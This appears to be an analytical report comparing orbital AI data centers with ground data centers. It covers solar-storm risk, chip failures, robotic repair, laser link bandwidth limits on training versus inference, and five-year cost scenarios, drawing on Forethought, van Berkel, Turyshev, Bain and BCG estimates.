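A solar storm can affect a whole fleet at once, which makes spare satellites much less useful. X-rays and ultraviolet light reach Earth in eight minutes and can disrupt sensors. Fast particles follow in about an hour and flip many more bits than usual. A cloud of plasma may arrive between 18 hours and several days later and heat the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows satellites.

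Drag has caused the clearest losses so far. In February 2022, a moderate storm brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites. They were still at 210 kilometers, and satellites at the usual 550 kilometers compensated with their thrusters. Of about 15,000 satellites over the past 40 years, space weather has damaged or destroyed only a handful, mostly in much higher orbits, according to Forethought.

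A solar storm as strong as the Carrington event of 1859 would be a more serious threat. Forethought estimates that one occurs every 150 to 500 years, or a 1–3% chance during a satellite's five-year life. Operators could switch off the computers and turn the satellites edge-on to reduce drag, but Forethought doesn't know whether that would be enough.

### What chips in orbit have shown so far

Too few AI chips have flown to measure a failure rate. Neither Starcloud, with one H100 in orbit, nor Google, with four TPUs, appears to have published failure data. Even if all four TPUs last a year, it will prove little, because the chance of that happening is 69% at an annual failure rate of 9%, and still 24% at a rate of 30%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 9% would require about 32 chips to run for a year without a failure.

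Google's satellite could provide more data on bit flips. Four chips running all year should produce about 35 silent errors, but these run for only 15 minutes at a time, so the real number will be much lower. The flight also tests whether the chips survive launch, which according to Rojas lasts about ten minutes and subjects them to up to ten times the force of gravity. Launch damage to solder and connectors may not show up until the satellite starts operating.

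Larger numbers may come from hardware that Nvidia and SpaceX have designed together. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned for space. SpaceX's first data-center satellite, AI1, should carry 120 kilowatts of computing, so even a few dozen satellites would give a useful failure rate within months. *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing* (James, 2026) describes AI1's chip payload as interchangeable, which probably means SpaceX can fit different chips before launch, rather than swap them in orbit.

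### Repair by robot

Forethought rules out repairs in orbit for the foreseeable future. Turyshev has designed a system that would allow them, in which each megawatt of computing is divided into 200 removable modules across ten satellites, with one more satellite in reserve. Each module would provide five kilowatts and weigh about 25 kilograms. Robots would replace broken modules and also swap working ones for newer models about every four years. Counting batteries, pumps and other parts, the robots would make 393 to 419 replacements per megawatt each year, only about 70 of them for failed or worn-out parts.

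A module that loses its cooling warms by about 0.4°C per second and could overheat within a minute, so the satellite has to cut its power before a robot disconnects it. Turyshev wants the robots to be reliable enough that no more than one replacement in 1,000 needs outside help.

A gigawatt of orbital data centers would need about 400,000 replacements a year and up to 25 tonnes of new parts a day. Astronauts couldn't keep up, and a crew of four to six would cost an estimated $500 million to $1.5 billion a year, according to *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026).

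The main attraction of replacing only the computing modules is keeping the solar panels and radiators when the chips become obsolete. Turyshev calculates that replacing entire satellites every four years would take 12.5 tonnes of launches per megawatt per year, compared with 1.25 tonnes for the modules alone. The other spare parts, supplies and packaging his system needs bring maintenance to about 6.6 tonnes a year. Robots, spares and the reserve satellite also raise the initial weight from 49 to 61 tonnes per megawatt. Spread over a life of 10 to 15 years, those 61 tonnes add another four to six tonnes a year.

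The total launched for repair is therefore 11 to 13 tonnes a year. Replacing Turyshev's whole 49-tonne version every five years, with 25% extra for failed chips, would take about 12 tonnes a year. Replacing the lighter satellites in Forethought's middle scenario would take about nine. Repair would still save money on building solar panels and radiators, but it wouldn't reduce the mass an operator has to launch.

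Robotic servicing is also at an early stage. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) notes that the Mission Robotic Vehicle, a servicing spacecraft, launched in July 2026, but that the launch didn't demonstrate a completed repair. NASA canceled its OSAM-1 servicing mission after technical problems, delays and rising costs. OSAM-1 was meant to service a satellite that wasn't designed for it, which is harder than replacing a standard module. Still, no robot has come close to making hundreds of replacements a year in orbit, so the first orbital data centers will almost certainly be disposable.

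## Data links and the work orbital computers can do

Forethought expects slow links between satellites to limit orbital data centers to inference at first. This is mostly right, although the limit on training depends heavily on the training method.

### Why training needs faster links than inference

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. In the arrangement that van Berkel analyzes, every rack of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different portion of the training text. Each rack calculates how to change the parameters so that the model predicts that portion better. The racks then average their results before starting the next step, so that every copy changes in the same way.

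In July 2026, van Berkel estimated the size of this exchange for a trillion-parameter model running on 8,000 racks that together draw about a gigawatt. At each step, the racks read a million tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) and share about 12 terabytes of data. His assumptions imply that the calculations for one step take about three milliseconds on the ground. To keep up, the network has to carry roughly 4,000 terabytes per second between the two halves of the racks, and the ground network he assumes can carry 28,800.

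Each of those racks has 72 links of 800 gigabits per second (Gbps). Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 Gbps, and each satellite has only a handful. A satellite with four to six of the fastest lasers has about a hundredth of a rack's capacity, and relaying its neighbors' data uses up much of that.

Van Berkel imagined 8,000 satellites, each with about one rack of computing, arranged in a flat sheet or a cube. The sheet could carry 2.25 terabytes per second between its two halves, and the cube could carry 10. After three milliseconds of calculation, sharing 12 terabytes would take 5.3 seconds in the sheet and 1.2 seconds in the cube. The chips would be idle more than 99% of the time, and training would take 400 to 1,800 times as long as on the ground. Van Berkel's own estimate is that the cost would rise more than 100 times, which he calls a rough indication.

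Inference avoids the problem if the model fits on one satellite, because the lasers then carry only questions and answers, and the chips run as fast as they would on Earth. Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks can serve a trillion-parameter model, and that each request occupies them for seconds to minutes.

### Satellites flying in formation

Google's Project Suncatcher would speed up the links by bringing the satellites closer together. A laser beam spreads as it travels. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a beam from a 10-centimeter telescope is at least 190 meters wide after 5,000 kilometers, so the receiver catches only about 1.6 millionths of a watt. The fast transceivers that data centers use need about 150 times as much light. Halving the distance quadruples the light received, so at a few hundred kilometers there is enough for 24 channels of 400 Gbps each. The total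 is almost 10 terabits per second (Tbps), which is what Google thinks each link needs.

Google wants to fly the satellites much closer than that, because at short range a telescope can be divided into several smaller ones, each with its own beam. Four beams fit at 1.25 kilometers and 16 at 320 meters. Google's example is a flat group of 81 satellites within a kilometer of a central one, at an altitude of 650 kilometers. Neighboring satellites would stay roughly 100 to 200 meters apart.

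The satellites could hold this formation without constantly firing their thrusters. Their orbits would differ slightly but take the same time to complete, so the group would change shape during each orbit and then return to its original arrangement. Earth's equatorial bulge would gradually distort the pattern. In Google's simulation, correcting for this takes a speed change of less than 3 meters per second per year for each kilometer between a satellite and the formation's center, which is a small correction for a satellite.

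The fast link has so far worked only on a laboratory bench, carrying 800 Gbps in each direction over a short distance. Forethought credits Suncatcher with 1–2 Tbps per pair of transceivers, which matches the bench result only if both directions are counted together. Even then, the bench result is less than a fifth of Google's target. The lasers must also be aimed to within about a millionth of a radian, or 5 millimeters at 5 kilometers. Commercial laser terminals already achieve this accuracy, but not with many beams inside a tight formation.

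Size is another difficulty. If each of the 81 satellites had 120 kilowatts of computing, like SpaceX's planned AI1, the group would have about 10 megawatts. Van Berkel says training a leading model takes tens of megawatts, a figure that is growing 2.2-fold a year. At the same spacing, a gigawatt of 100-kilowatt satellites would need a formation about 11 kilometers in radius. Satellites as wide as AI1, about 70 meters, would at times pass within 30 meters of each other.

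Jewett (2026), in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, reports that Google has a deal to launch Suncatcher satellites on a New Glenn rocket. New Glenn's 45-tonne capacity would be enough, by weight, for 78 satellites as heavy as a Starlink V2 Mini, though it can carry less to a dawn-dusk orbit. So a whole formation might fit on one or two launches.

### Modules on a shared spine

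Starcloud's long-term design docks 40-megawatt modules to a central spine and replaces most of the lasers with cables, so data could move between modules much as it does between racks on Earth. Twenty-five modules would total a gigawatt, and even one would have enough power for the kind of training run that van Berkel describes.

Nobody has assembled a station like this in space. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues rejected such stations for Google because people or robots would have to build them, the structure would add weight, and a large station would have more trouble avoiding debris.

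The modules would also have to be very light. To fit on one Starship with a payload of 150 tonnes, a 40-megawatt module could weigh at most 3.75 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev allows 3 to 12 kilograms per kilowatt just for packaging, cooling and distributing power to the computers. The station would solve the bandwidth problem, but building it may be a harder problem.

Gaalema and colleagues designed a satellite that would unroll after launch, with half-meter copper connections that would carry 800 Gbps between neighboring panels. This gives each satellite more computing power without assembly in orbit, but training a model across several satellites would still require laser links.

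### The connection to Earth

A signal takes about two milliseconds to reach a satellite 600 kilometers overhead, but satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit pass over most places only around sunrise and sunset. At noon on the equator, the nearest one is a quarter of the way around the world, so a request has to travel about 11,000 kilometers through other satellites. That takes about 37 milliseconds each way, plus a short delay at each relay. A chatbot user who waits several seconds for an answer wouldn't notice the delay, though someone controlling a machine remotely might.

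Capacity is harder to guarantee than speed. The record for a laser link from low orbit to the ground is 200 Gbps, which a NASA mission set in 2023, but clouds block lasers and a satellite is seldom in view of a ground station. Turyshev assumes that a station is in view 20% of the time and that 30% of the capacity goes to interruptions and error correction. With four stations, each under clear skies half the time, at least one is usable 94% of the time. The average rate is then

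200 Gbps × 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.94 ≈ 26 Gbps

More stations would hardly help a single satellite, because clouds are no longer the main limit, but they would help a large fleet, whose satellites have to take turns. If 10,000 satellites shared 100 stations that could each handle ten satellites at once, each satellite would get a tenth of that average.

Radio works through clouds but carries less data than lasers. According to *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026), SpaceX's license lets it use two radio bands, each 500 megahertz wide, to back up the lasers between satellites. SpaceX also plans to connect the satellites to Starlink, which already has a large network of radio links to the ground.

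Turyshev judges whether a job suits orbit by its communication intensity, the amount of data it exchanges with Earth for each unit of energy the computers use. A satellite's own ground link limits the intensity it can support. At 26 Gbps and 80% use of the computers, the limit is 148 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour (GB/kWh) for a 100-kilowatt satellite and 14.8 GB/kWh for a one-megawatt satellite. If the smaller satellite has to share ground stations as in the example above, its limit also drops to 14.8 GB/kWh.

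### A chatbot, a training run and a satellite image

Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours. If the question and answer take up 10 kilobytes, the intensity is 0.04 GB/kWh, several hundred times below the lower ceiling. A 100-kilowatt satellite could answer about 90 such requests a second and would need less than 10 megabits per second, about as much as a household streaming video. A request that included a five-megabyte photo but used the same energy would have an intensity of 21 GB/kWh, too much for a satellite that shares ground stations.

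A training run needs even less contact with Earth. For a trillion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the text takes up about 60 terabytes and the finished model about two. With the chips van Berkel assumes, the run uses about 12 gigawatt-hours, so it transfers 0.005 GB per kWh. Video would add far more data. Uploading 10 petabytes at 26 Gbps would take 35 days, and Turyshev warns that this initial upload could become the main obstacle.

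By this measure, training is one of the best jobs for orbit. But Turyshev deliberately excludes traffic between satellites, which in this example is about three million times larger than traffic with Earth.

The third job is finding ships in satellite images. Suppose an image is one gigabyte and analyzing it takes 10 watt-hours. Sending the image up from an archive on Earth would make the intensity 100 GB/kWh. If a camera satellite took the picture and passed it directly to a computer in orbit, the computer would only have to send down a 10-kilobyte list of ships.

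| Job | Data exchanged with Earth | Energy used | Intensity (GB/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text request to a chatbot | 10 kilobytes | 0.24 Wh | 0.04 |
| Same, with a photo | 5 megabytes | 0.24 Wh | 21 |
| Training run on text | 62 terabytes | 12 GWh | 0.005 |
| Image analysis, image sent from Earth | 1 gigabyte | 10 Wh | 100 |
| Image analysis, image taken in orbit | 10 kilobytes | 10 Wh | 0.001 |

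Jobs like the last one are the most natural use for computers in orbit, and satellites already do some of them. *AI Infrastructure in Space* lists cloud detection, analysis of a satellite's own condition and autonomous planning. In *When to compute in space*, Thummala and Falco (2025) argue that the more a calculation shrinks the data, the stronger the case for doing it on board. Computing in space also helps when a spacecraft must react quickly. In their hypothetical example, a cyberattack on a spacecraft has to be detected within a quarter of a second. The spacecraft's own computer and an orbital data center are fast enough to do this, but computers on the ground are not.

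But there isn't nearly enough of this work to fill large data centers. A camera satellite that took 10,000 of these images a day would need only about four kilowatts of computing, so using a gigawatt would take about 240,000 such satellites. Orbital data centers on the scale that Forethought considers would have to serve mainly people on Earth.

### Is inference enough?

AI companies don't publish how they divide their computing between training and inference, so outsiders don't know the exact split, but it may not matter much. To reach Forethought's threshold of 10% of new capacity through inference alone, orbit would have to host 30% of new inference capacity if inference were a third of the total, 20% if it were half and 15% if it were two-thirds. The limit on training therefore wouldn't prevent orbit from becoming important, but it would make it hard for orbit to host most of the new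 capacity.

Training and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. The attempts are a form of inference, and satellites could run them separately. Labs also train many small models as experiments, and some of these would fit on a single satellite.

SpaceX's plans fit Forethought's conclusion. InternetUA's *Мільйон супутників для ШІ* (2026) describes AI1 satellites that run models and answer requests on board, with two prototypes due in early 2027. SpaceX also owns xAI, which would be a ready customer.

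A large model should fit on one of these satellites. According to the Chinese commentator 反熵 (2026), in *星链之后，马斯克为什么又盯上了太空算力？*, Nvidia has confirmed that AI1 uses the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized computer with 72 GPUs. The version for data centers on Earth has 288 gigabytes of fast memory per GPU, about 20.7 terabytes in total. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte. Even a model ten times larger would leave about half the memory free for the conversations it handles. The leading labs don't disclose the size of their models, but few of the models are likely to be too big to fit. Uploading a one-terabyte model would take about five minutes at 26 Gbps, so updates wouldn't be a problem either.

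*Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes two kinds of constellation for anything too large for one satellite. Satellites spread around the Earth would handle requests close to users and pass the harder ones to tight formations in dawn-dusk orbits. The formations would need fast links only among the few satellites that share a model.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Van Berkel concludes that training leading models in orbit at a competitive cost isn't credible within two or three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic. Of the remedies he considers, Google's 10 Tbps links would help most. Putting more computing on each satellite would make things worse in his model, because the fleet would have fewer satellites and so fewer links between its two halves. Dedicated communications satellites could act as switches, as in a ground network, but would need a very large number of precisely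 aimed lasers.

Van Berkel's result also depends heavily on how much text the racks read between exchanges. A million tokens split among 8,000 racks is only 125 tokens per rack. Meta used up to 16 million tokens per step for its largest Llama 3 model, and in van Berkel's model, reading 16 times as much text per step cuts the number of exchanges for the same work to one-sixteenth. His gigawatt fleet is also far larger than today's training runs, which he puts at tens of megawatts.

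Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to averaging across all the racks, but the racks could average less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before comparing results with the others. In tests, it worked about as well as ordinary training with about 500 times less communication. Those tests used eight groups and models of at most 400 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about training a trillion-parameter model across thousands of satellites.

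Van Berkel's model gives these slowdowns for different assumptions, compared with the same number of racks on the ground:

| Laser links | Tokens per step | 8,000 satellites, sheet | 8,000 satellites, cube | 300 satellites, sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbps | 1 million | 1,800× | 400× | 350× |
| 800 Gbps | 1 million | 220× | 50× | 43× |
| 10 Tbps | 1 million | 18× | 4× | 3.5× |
| 100 Gbps | 16 million | 110× | 25× | 22× |
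| 800 Gbps | 16 million | 14× | 3× | 2.7× |
| 10 Tbps | 16 million | 1.1× | none | none |
| 100 Gbps, averaging every 500 steps | 1 million | 3.6× | none | none |

The lower rows are much more encouraging than van Berkel's conclusion. With larger steps and the link speed Google has reached in a bench test, 300 satellites in a flat formation would train a model 2.7 times more slowly than racks on the ground. But all of these figures are optimistic. They ignore delays as data passes between satellites, and van Berkel notes that the usual averaging methods send the data across such a network more than once.

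Even a modest slowdown would be expensive, because chips are the largest cost of a data center. If training took 1.5 times as long in orbit, an operator would need 50% more chips to finish on time. Forethought estimates that computing hardware costs $25.6 billion per gigawatt, so the extra chips would add $12.8 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt data center, not counting the cost of launching and powering them.

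## The total cost of a gigawatt in orbit and on Earth

Chips also dominate Forethought's overall comparison of costs. Forethought estimates what a gigawatt of computing would cost over five years in six scenarios, three on the ground and three in orbit. Every total includes the same $25.6 billion of computing hardware, and subtracting it leaves the costs that depend on location:

| Scenario | Five-year total ($B) | Without computing hardware ($B) |
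|---|---|---|
| Earth, grid connection | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Earth, solar and batteries | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Earth, solar with gas backup | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg, 17% mass saving | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg, 54% mass saving | 30.3 | 4.7 |

The middle orbital scenario costs $1.8 billion less than the cheapest ground scenario. That saving is 16% of the costs that depend on location but 5% of the total, and it would disappear if chips for orbit cost 7% more than chips for the ground. A 7% difference in chip cost is quite possible, since SpaceX plans to fly an Nvidia platform redesigned for space.

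Forethought's totals for a gigawatt on Earth look about right. Forethought spreads the cost of buildings, cooling and power equipment over 20 years, so a quarter of it counts toward each five-year period. Van Berkel lists $27 billion to $41 billion of these costs for a gigawatt, plus $0.9 billion a year to run the site. A quarter of the first figure plus five years of running costs comes to between $11 billion and $15 billion, close to Forethought's range.

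Cheap solar power, the main argument for orbit, contributes little to the result. The solar plant with gas backup in Forethought's appendix costs about $1.5 billion per gigawatt for each five years of use, with its cost spread over a 20-year life. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, buying and launching Starlink-like solar arrays costs about $3.0 billion per gigawatt, and the lighter arrays cost $1.6 billion. Orbit's savings in the middle scenario therefore have to come from avoiding a ground site's other costs, such as the building, cooling, land, staff and taxes, and orbit is cheaper only if a satellite costs less than all of those combined.

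### What a satellite weighs

In Forethought's slow-growth scenario, 1,095 Starship launches carry about four gigawatts of computing. At 150 tonnes per launch, that is 41 kilograms per kilowatt. Forethought also says that 145 launches a year would carry perhaps half a gigawatt, which works out to 44 kilograms per kilowatt.

At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt orbital data center weighs 41,000 tonnes. Launching it would cost $61.5 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, more than twice the price of the computers. The launch would cost $10.3 billion at $250 per kilogram and $4.1 billion at $100.

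Others assume very different weights. Turyshev expects 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. The consultancy Bain & Company estimates that a gigawatt would take about 1,000 launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9, which carries 23 tonnes. That implies about 23 kilograms per kilowatt. BCG, another consultancy, estimates that launching a gigawatt at $1,500 per kilogram would cost $30 billion, which implies 20 kilograms per kilowatt. Van Berkel uses Elon Musk's figure of 10.

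| Estimate | Mass (kg/kW) | Launch at $1,500/kg ($B per GW) | At $250/kg | At $100/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, used by van Berkel | 10 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| BCG | 20 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Bain | 23 | 34.5 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Turyshev, low end | 34 | 51.0 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| Forethought | 41 | 61.5 | 10.3 | 4.1 |
| Turyshev, high end | 59 | 88.5 | 14.8 | 5.9 |

Judging by Starlink satellites, the first orbital data centers will probably weigh nearer 40 kilograms per kilowatt than 10. By van Berkel's figures, a Starlink V3 weighs 2,000 kilograms and has about 100 kilowatts of solar panels, or 20 kilograms per kilowatt. But Forethought calculates that a satellite needs 1.6 kilowatts of panels for each kilowatt it must still deliver after five years, which raises the figure to 32. Computers and larger radiators would add more weight, and leaving out some of Starlink's antennas would hardly offset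 it. If Forethought's lower estimate of the V3's power, about 50 kilowatts, is right, the figure doubles to 64.

### Cheaper launches and lighter satellites

Forethought's three orbital scenarios assume different launch costs, and the second and third also assume hardware that is 17% and 54% lighter than equipment built for the ground. If these reductions apply to the whole satellite, its mass falls from 41 kilograms per kilowatt to 34 in the second scenario and 19 in the third. If they apply only to the servers, the satellite's mass falls by less.

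Allowing for Forethought's 38% surcharge, which applies to launches as well as hardware, the total falls from one scenario to the next for these reasons:

| Source of saving | From $250 to $100/kg ($B) | From $100 to $50/kg ($B) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper launches | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Lighter satellites | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cheaper satellite hardware | 3.7 | 1.3 |

The last row shows what remains after accounting for launch cost and weight, which is a large amount in the first step. If launch costs fell from $250 to $100 per kilogram and nothing else improved, the orbital total would be $39.7 billion instead of $35.0 billion. At $39.7 billion, orbit would be cheaper than solar and batteries on Earth, but more expensive than the grid or solar with gas.

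So the launch cost at which orbit matches the ground depends heavily on which of the three satellites SpaceX or anyone else manages to build:

| Satellite | Parity with solar and gas ($/kg) | Parity with grid ($/kg) | Parity with solar and batteries ($/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario, 41 kg/kW | 49 | 63 | 149 |
| Second scenario, 34 kg/kW | 138 | 155 | 260 |
| Third scenario, 19 kg/kW | 300 | 330 | 519 |

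Forethought's headline break-even launch cost of about $100 per kilogram is reasonable for its second satellite. The first satellite would break even at half that cost, and the third at a cost that Starship could reach by reusing only its booster.

Reducing weight is worth more when launches are expensive. At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, a 54% reduction in mass is worth $7.6 billion per gigawatt, including the surcharge. At $50 per kilogram, it is worth $1.5 billion, so it might not be worth using more expensive materials to save weight.

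### What a satellite costs to build

Subtracting the surcharge and launch costs from Forethought's totals leaves about $6.1 billion per gigawatt for building the satellites in the first scenario, $3.4 billion in the second and $2.5 billion in the third. This has to cover the solar arrays, radiators, frame, propulsion, batteries, laser links, assembly and testing. The lighter solar array accounts for only about $0.4 billion of the drop between the first and second scenarios, so the other parts must become much cheaper too.

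SpaceX's planned AI1 satellite would carry 120 kilowatts of computing, so a gigawatt would take about 8,300 of them. In the second scenario, each satellite could cost about $410,000 to build, not counting roughly $3 million of computers on board.

That is very cheap for a spacecraft. Forethought puts the cost of replacing a satellite in the low millions of dollars. If a Starlink V2 Mini costs $1 million to replace, including $600 per kilogram for launch (Bain's estimate for Falcon 9), then building the 575-kilogram satellite costs about $655,000, or $1,140 per kilogram. The second scenario therefore requires a satellite about seven times as heavy, computers included, for less than two-thirds of the price.

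In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Forethought's report, one reader understood the model to allow about $4 billion per gigawatt, or $4 per watt, for everything except the chips, solar panels and radiators. That would be about a hundredth of what competitive suppliers charge today, which the reader thought ambitious even for a company that makes its own parts on automated lines. The reader also complained that Forethought says little about how much more complicated a satellite is than a modular building.

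Starlink suggests a smaller gap. A V2 Mini satellite costs $655,000 and has 28 kilowatts of solar power, which works out to about $23 per watt. That is four to seven times what Forethought's first two scenarios allow for the whole satellite apart from its computers. Part of the difference is that a Starlink satellite carries antennas for serving thousands of customers on the ground, and that a star tracker costs the same whether the satellite has 28 kilowatts of power or 120. A data center satellite should therefore cost less per watt, and making thousands of them a year would lower the price further.

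But in the second scenario, orbit would lose its advantage over solar with gas if the hardware cost $4.7 billion instead of $3.4 billion. If the hardware cost twice as much as Forethought assumes, the total would reach $39.7 billion, and at Starlink's price per watt the total would be about $62 billion. Even free launches would save only $4.7 billion. Once launches cost $100 per kilogram, the cost of building satellites matters at least as much as the cost of launching them, and Forethought's estimate of the building cost is the weaker of the two.

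### What other models find

Turyshev treats launch and construction as one expense. He estimates that the power, cooling and buildings of a data center on Earth cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. To match this, a satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt must cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. He puts the list price of a Falcon 9 launch alone at about $3,400 per kilogram.

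This allowance is too high because it compares the purchase price of a satellite that lasts about five years with that of a building that lasts 20. With Forethought's five-year ground costs, the allowance drops to between $280 and $420 per kilogram. Adding 25% extra hardware for failed chips lowers it to between $225 and $340. If launches cost $100 per kilogram, that leaves $125 to $240 to build each kilogram of satellite, far below the $1,140 estimated above for a V2 Mini.

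Turyshev also counts the cost of sending data to and from the ground, which isn't one of Forethought's categories. Every extra $1,000 per kilowatt for communications or operations reduces his allowance by $25 per kilogram. The cost of sending data depends on how much the work exchanges with the ground. At one cent per gigabyte, it would be about $3 million a year for a gigawatt of satellites answering text questions. For work that exchanged 15 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, it would be about $1 billion a year, enough to cancel orbit's advantage in the middle scenario within two years.

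Van Berkel estimates that launching a gigawatt of capacity would cost only $2 billion, using Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt and an expected launch price of $200 per kilogram. He calls this modest next to the $35 billion to $60 billion it takes to build a gigawatt data center on Earth. But he doesn't estimate the cost of building the satellites, so his figure shows only that light satellites would be cheap to launch.

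The space engineer Andrew McCalip has published a calculator that compares the two options. According to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, its baseline result is $42.4 billion for a gigawatt in orbit, almost three times the cost on the ground. *Crunching the numbers* reports that at a launch price of $200 per kilogram, the orbital cost falls to $12.1 billion, which is less than the cost on the ground. Both orbital totals seem to leave out the chips, which alone would cost more than $12.1 billion. Forethought's second satellite, also without chips, would cost about $14.1 billion at the same launch price, so the two models roughly agree.

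Leaving out the chips makes orbit look much worse today. With $25.6 billion of computing hardware added to both sides, McCalip's "almost 3x" becomes about 1.7. The estimates below all include chips:

| Estimate | Orbit ÷ ground, today | Orbit ÷ ground, later |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 3.2 | 0.95 at $100/kg |
| McCalip, with Forethought's chips | 1.7 | 0.94 at $200/kg |
| Bain | 1.5 | about 1 by the mid-2030s |
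| BCG | 2.5–3 | 1.5 within a decade, 1.1–1.2 with a fully developed Starship |

Forethought doesn't give a total cost for today. The 3.2 figure is based on launching its first satellite at $1,500 per kilogram, which brings the total to about $119 billion. Thunder Said Energy's *Data centers in space* puts orbital costs at about twice those of AI data centers on Earth.

Bain is less pessimistic about today's costs partly because it uses $600 per kilogram for Falcon 9, which is probably closer to what SpaceX spends than to what it charges. Bain thinks launch costs must fall to between $50 and $100 per kilogram, as Forethought does. But it also says launching 100 megawatts today would cost more than the computers, which is hard to reconcile with its other claims. At 23 kilograms per kilowatt and $600 per kilogram, the launch would cost $1.4 billion, and Forethought would put the computers at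 $2.6 billion. Bain must be assuming cheaper computers or heavier satellites.

BCG is the most skeptical of the four about the long run. It expects launch costs to fall to perhaps $100 per kilogram but still finds that orbit costs more, at $660 million to $750 million per megawatt over 20 years, compared with $230 million to $300 million on the ground. GPUs make up about half of the orbital figure, or at least $330 million, so the chips alone cost more than BCG's entire data center on Earth. Forethought assumes that chips cost the same in both places, but BCG evidently doesn't.

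Failed satellites may explain much of this. BCG assumes that a failure can force an operator to retire a whole satellite, along with its working chips. With lighter satellites and launches 67% cheaper than today, it finds that computing in orbit costs 1.8 times as much as on the ground at a failure rate of 30%, and 1.5 times as much at 10%. Parrack and Moorhouse said in Forethought's forum discussion that only about 1.1% of Starlink V2 satellites had failed three years into their five-year lives. If BCG's rates refer to a satellite's whole life, even 10% looks high. Computing satellites will have more parts that can break, but their owners will test them more carefully than SpaceX tests a Starlink, because each carries millions of dollars of chips.

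### What divides optimists from skeptics

None of these models puts launch costs much below $50 per kilogram, and in most of them launch eventually costs about $100 to $200 per kilogram. The models differ more in their assumptions about the satellite and the alternatives on Earth.

Optimists tend to assume that one company does everything. BCG points out that satellite makers, launch companies and data center operators each normally take a profit, and a company that did all three jobs could keep all of it. *Crunching the numbers* quotes a forecast by Johnston of Starcloud that customers might pay $100 to $200 per kilogram on Starship, while the cost to SpaceX could be as low as $20. In Forethought's middle scenario, a customer who paid $200 per kilogram would spend $39.7 billion per gigawatt, more than a grid-connected site on Earth would cost. SpaceX would spend about $31 billion if its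 own launch cost were $20 per kilogram.

Optimists also assume that companies on Earth will run short of power. *Space Datacenter TCO Model*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has two main scenarios. The base case assumes that data centers on Earth expand quickly, while the "Elon Musk" case assumes that they can't and makes more optimistic assumptions about launches and chip factories. If a site on Earth can't get power, the relevant comparison is with the money a company loses by waiting. Chips that cost $25.6 billion and last five years lose about $5.1 billion in value each year they sit idle, almost three times the cost advantage in Forethought's middle scenario. A sensible company would delay buying the chips, but it would still lose a year of revenue.

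Interest could change the result in either direction. If Forethought charges a quarter of a ground site's cost to each five-year period, it leaves out the interest on a 20-year investment. Including that interest at 8% would raise the ground site's cost by $3 billion to $6 billion relative to orbit, using van Berkel's equipment costs. But lenders would probably want more than 8% for an untested business in space. At 15%, the yearly payments on a five-year satellite are 19% higher than at 8%, and the operator pays the extra interest on the chips as well. That raises the middle scenario's $35.0 billion to the equivalent of $41.7 billion.

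SpaceX has given investors some reason to ask for a higher return. In a May 2026 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which van Berkel quotes, the company warned that its plan to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year relies on unproven innovations and that the timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine". Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and van Berkel notes that SpaceX questioned the timing rather than whether the plan would work. Still, SpaceX didn't give investors a date, although Musk has given one in public.

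### If costs on Earth also fall

Forethought compares the future cost of orbital data centers with the current cost of ground data centers. The comparison would be fair only if costs on Earth stayed the same, because a company choosing between the two in 2030 will pay 2030 prices for both.

Modest progress on the ground would remove orbit's small advantage in the middle scenario. If ground costs other than chips fell by 20%, solar with gas would total $34.6 billion, less than the $35.0 billion for orbit. For orbit to break even, launches would then have to cost at most about $91 per kilogram, or about $67 if those ground costs fell by 30%.

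Cooling alone might be enough. If the $3 billion that Forethought allows for cooling on Earth falls entirely within its five-year total, replacing it with Denkenberger's $0.7 billion lowers the total for solar with gas to $34.5 billion. Recent increases in the price of American solar equipment raise that total, but by less, because the power plant is a small part of it.

Bain expects launch costs per unit of computing to fall by as much as 80% by 2035, partly because newer chips do more work for the same power and weight. The same chips would also reduce the power, cooling and floor space a ground data center needs per unit of computing, so this part of the improvement doesn't bring orbit closer to cost parity with data centers on Earth.

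Operators on Earth are also freer to decide how long to keep their chips. The forum reader who questioned the cost of satellites pointed out that ground operators can run old chips for as long as they are useful, or sell them. If a ground operator used its chips for six years instead of five, the hardware cost for each five-year period would fall by $4.3 billion, more than twice orbit's advantage in the middle scenario. Ground operators can also replace chips early. Another reader suggested in a discussion of Forethought's report that the faster chips improve, the more it costs to be stuck with old ones in orbit.

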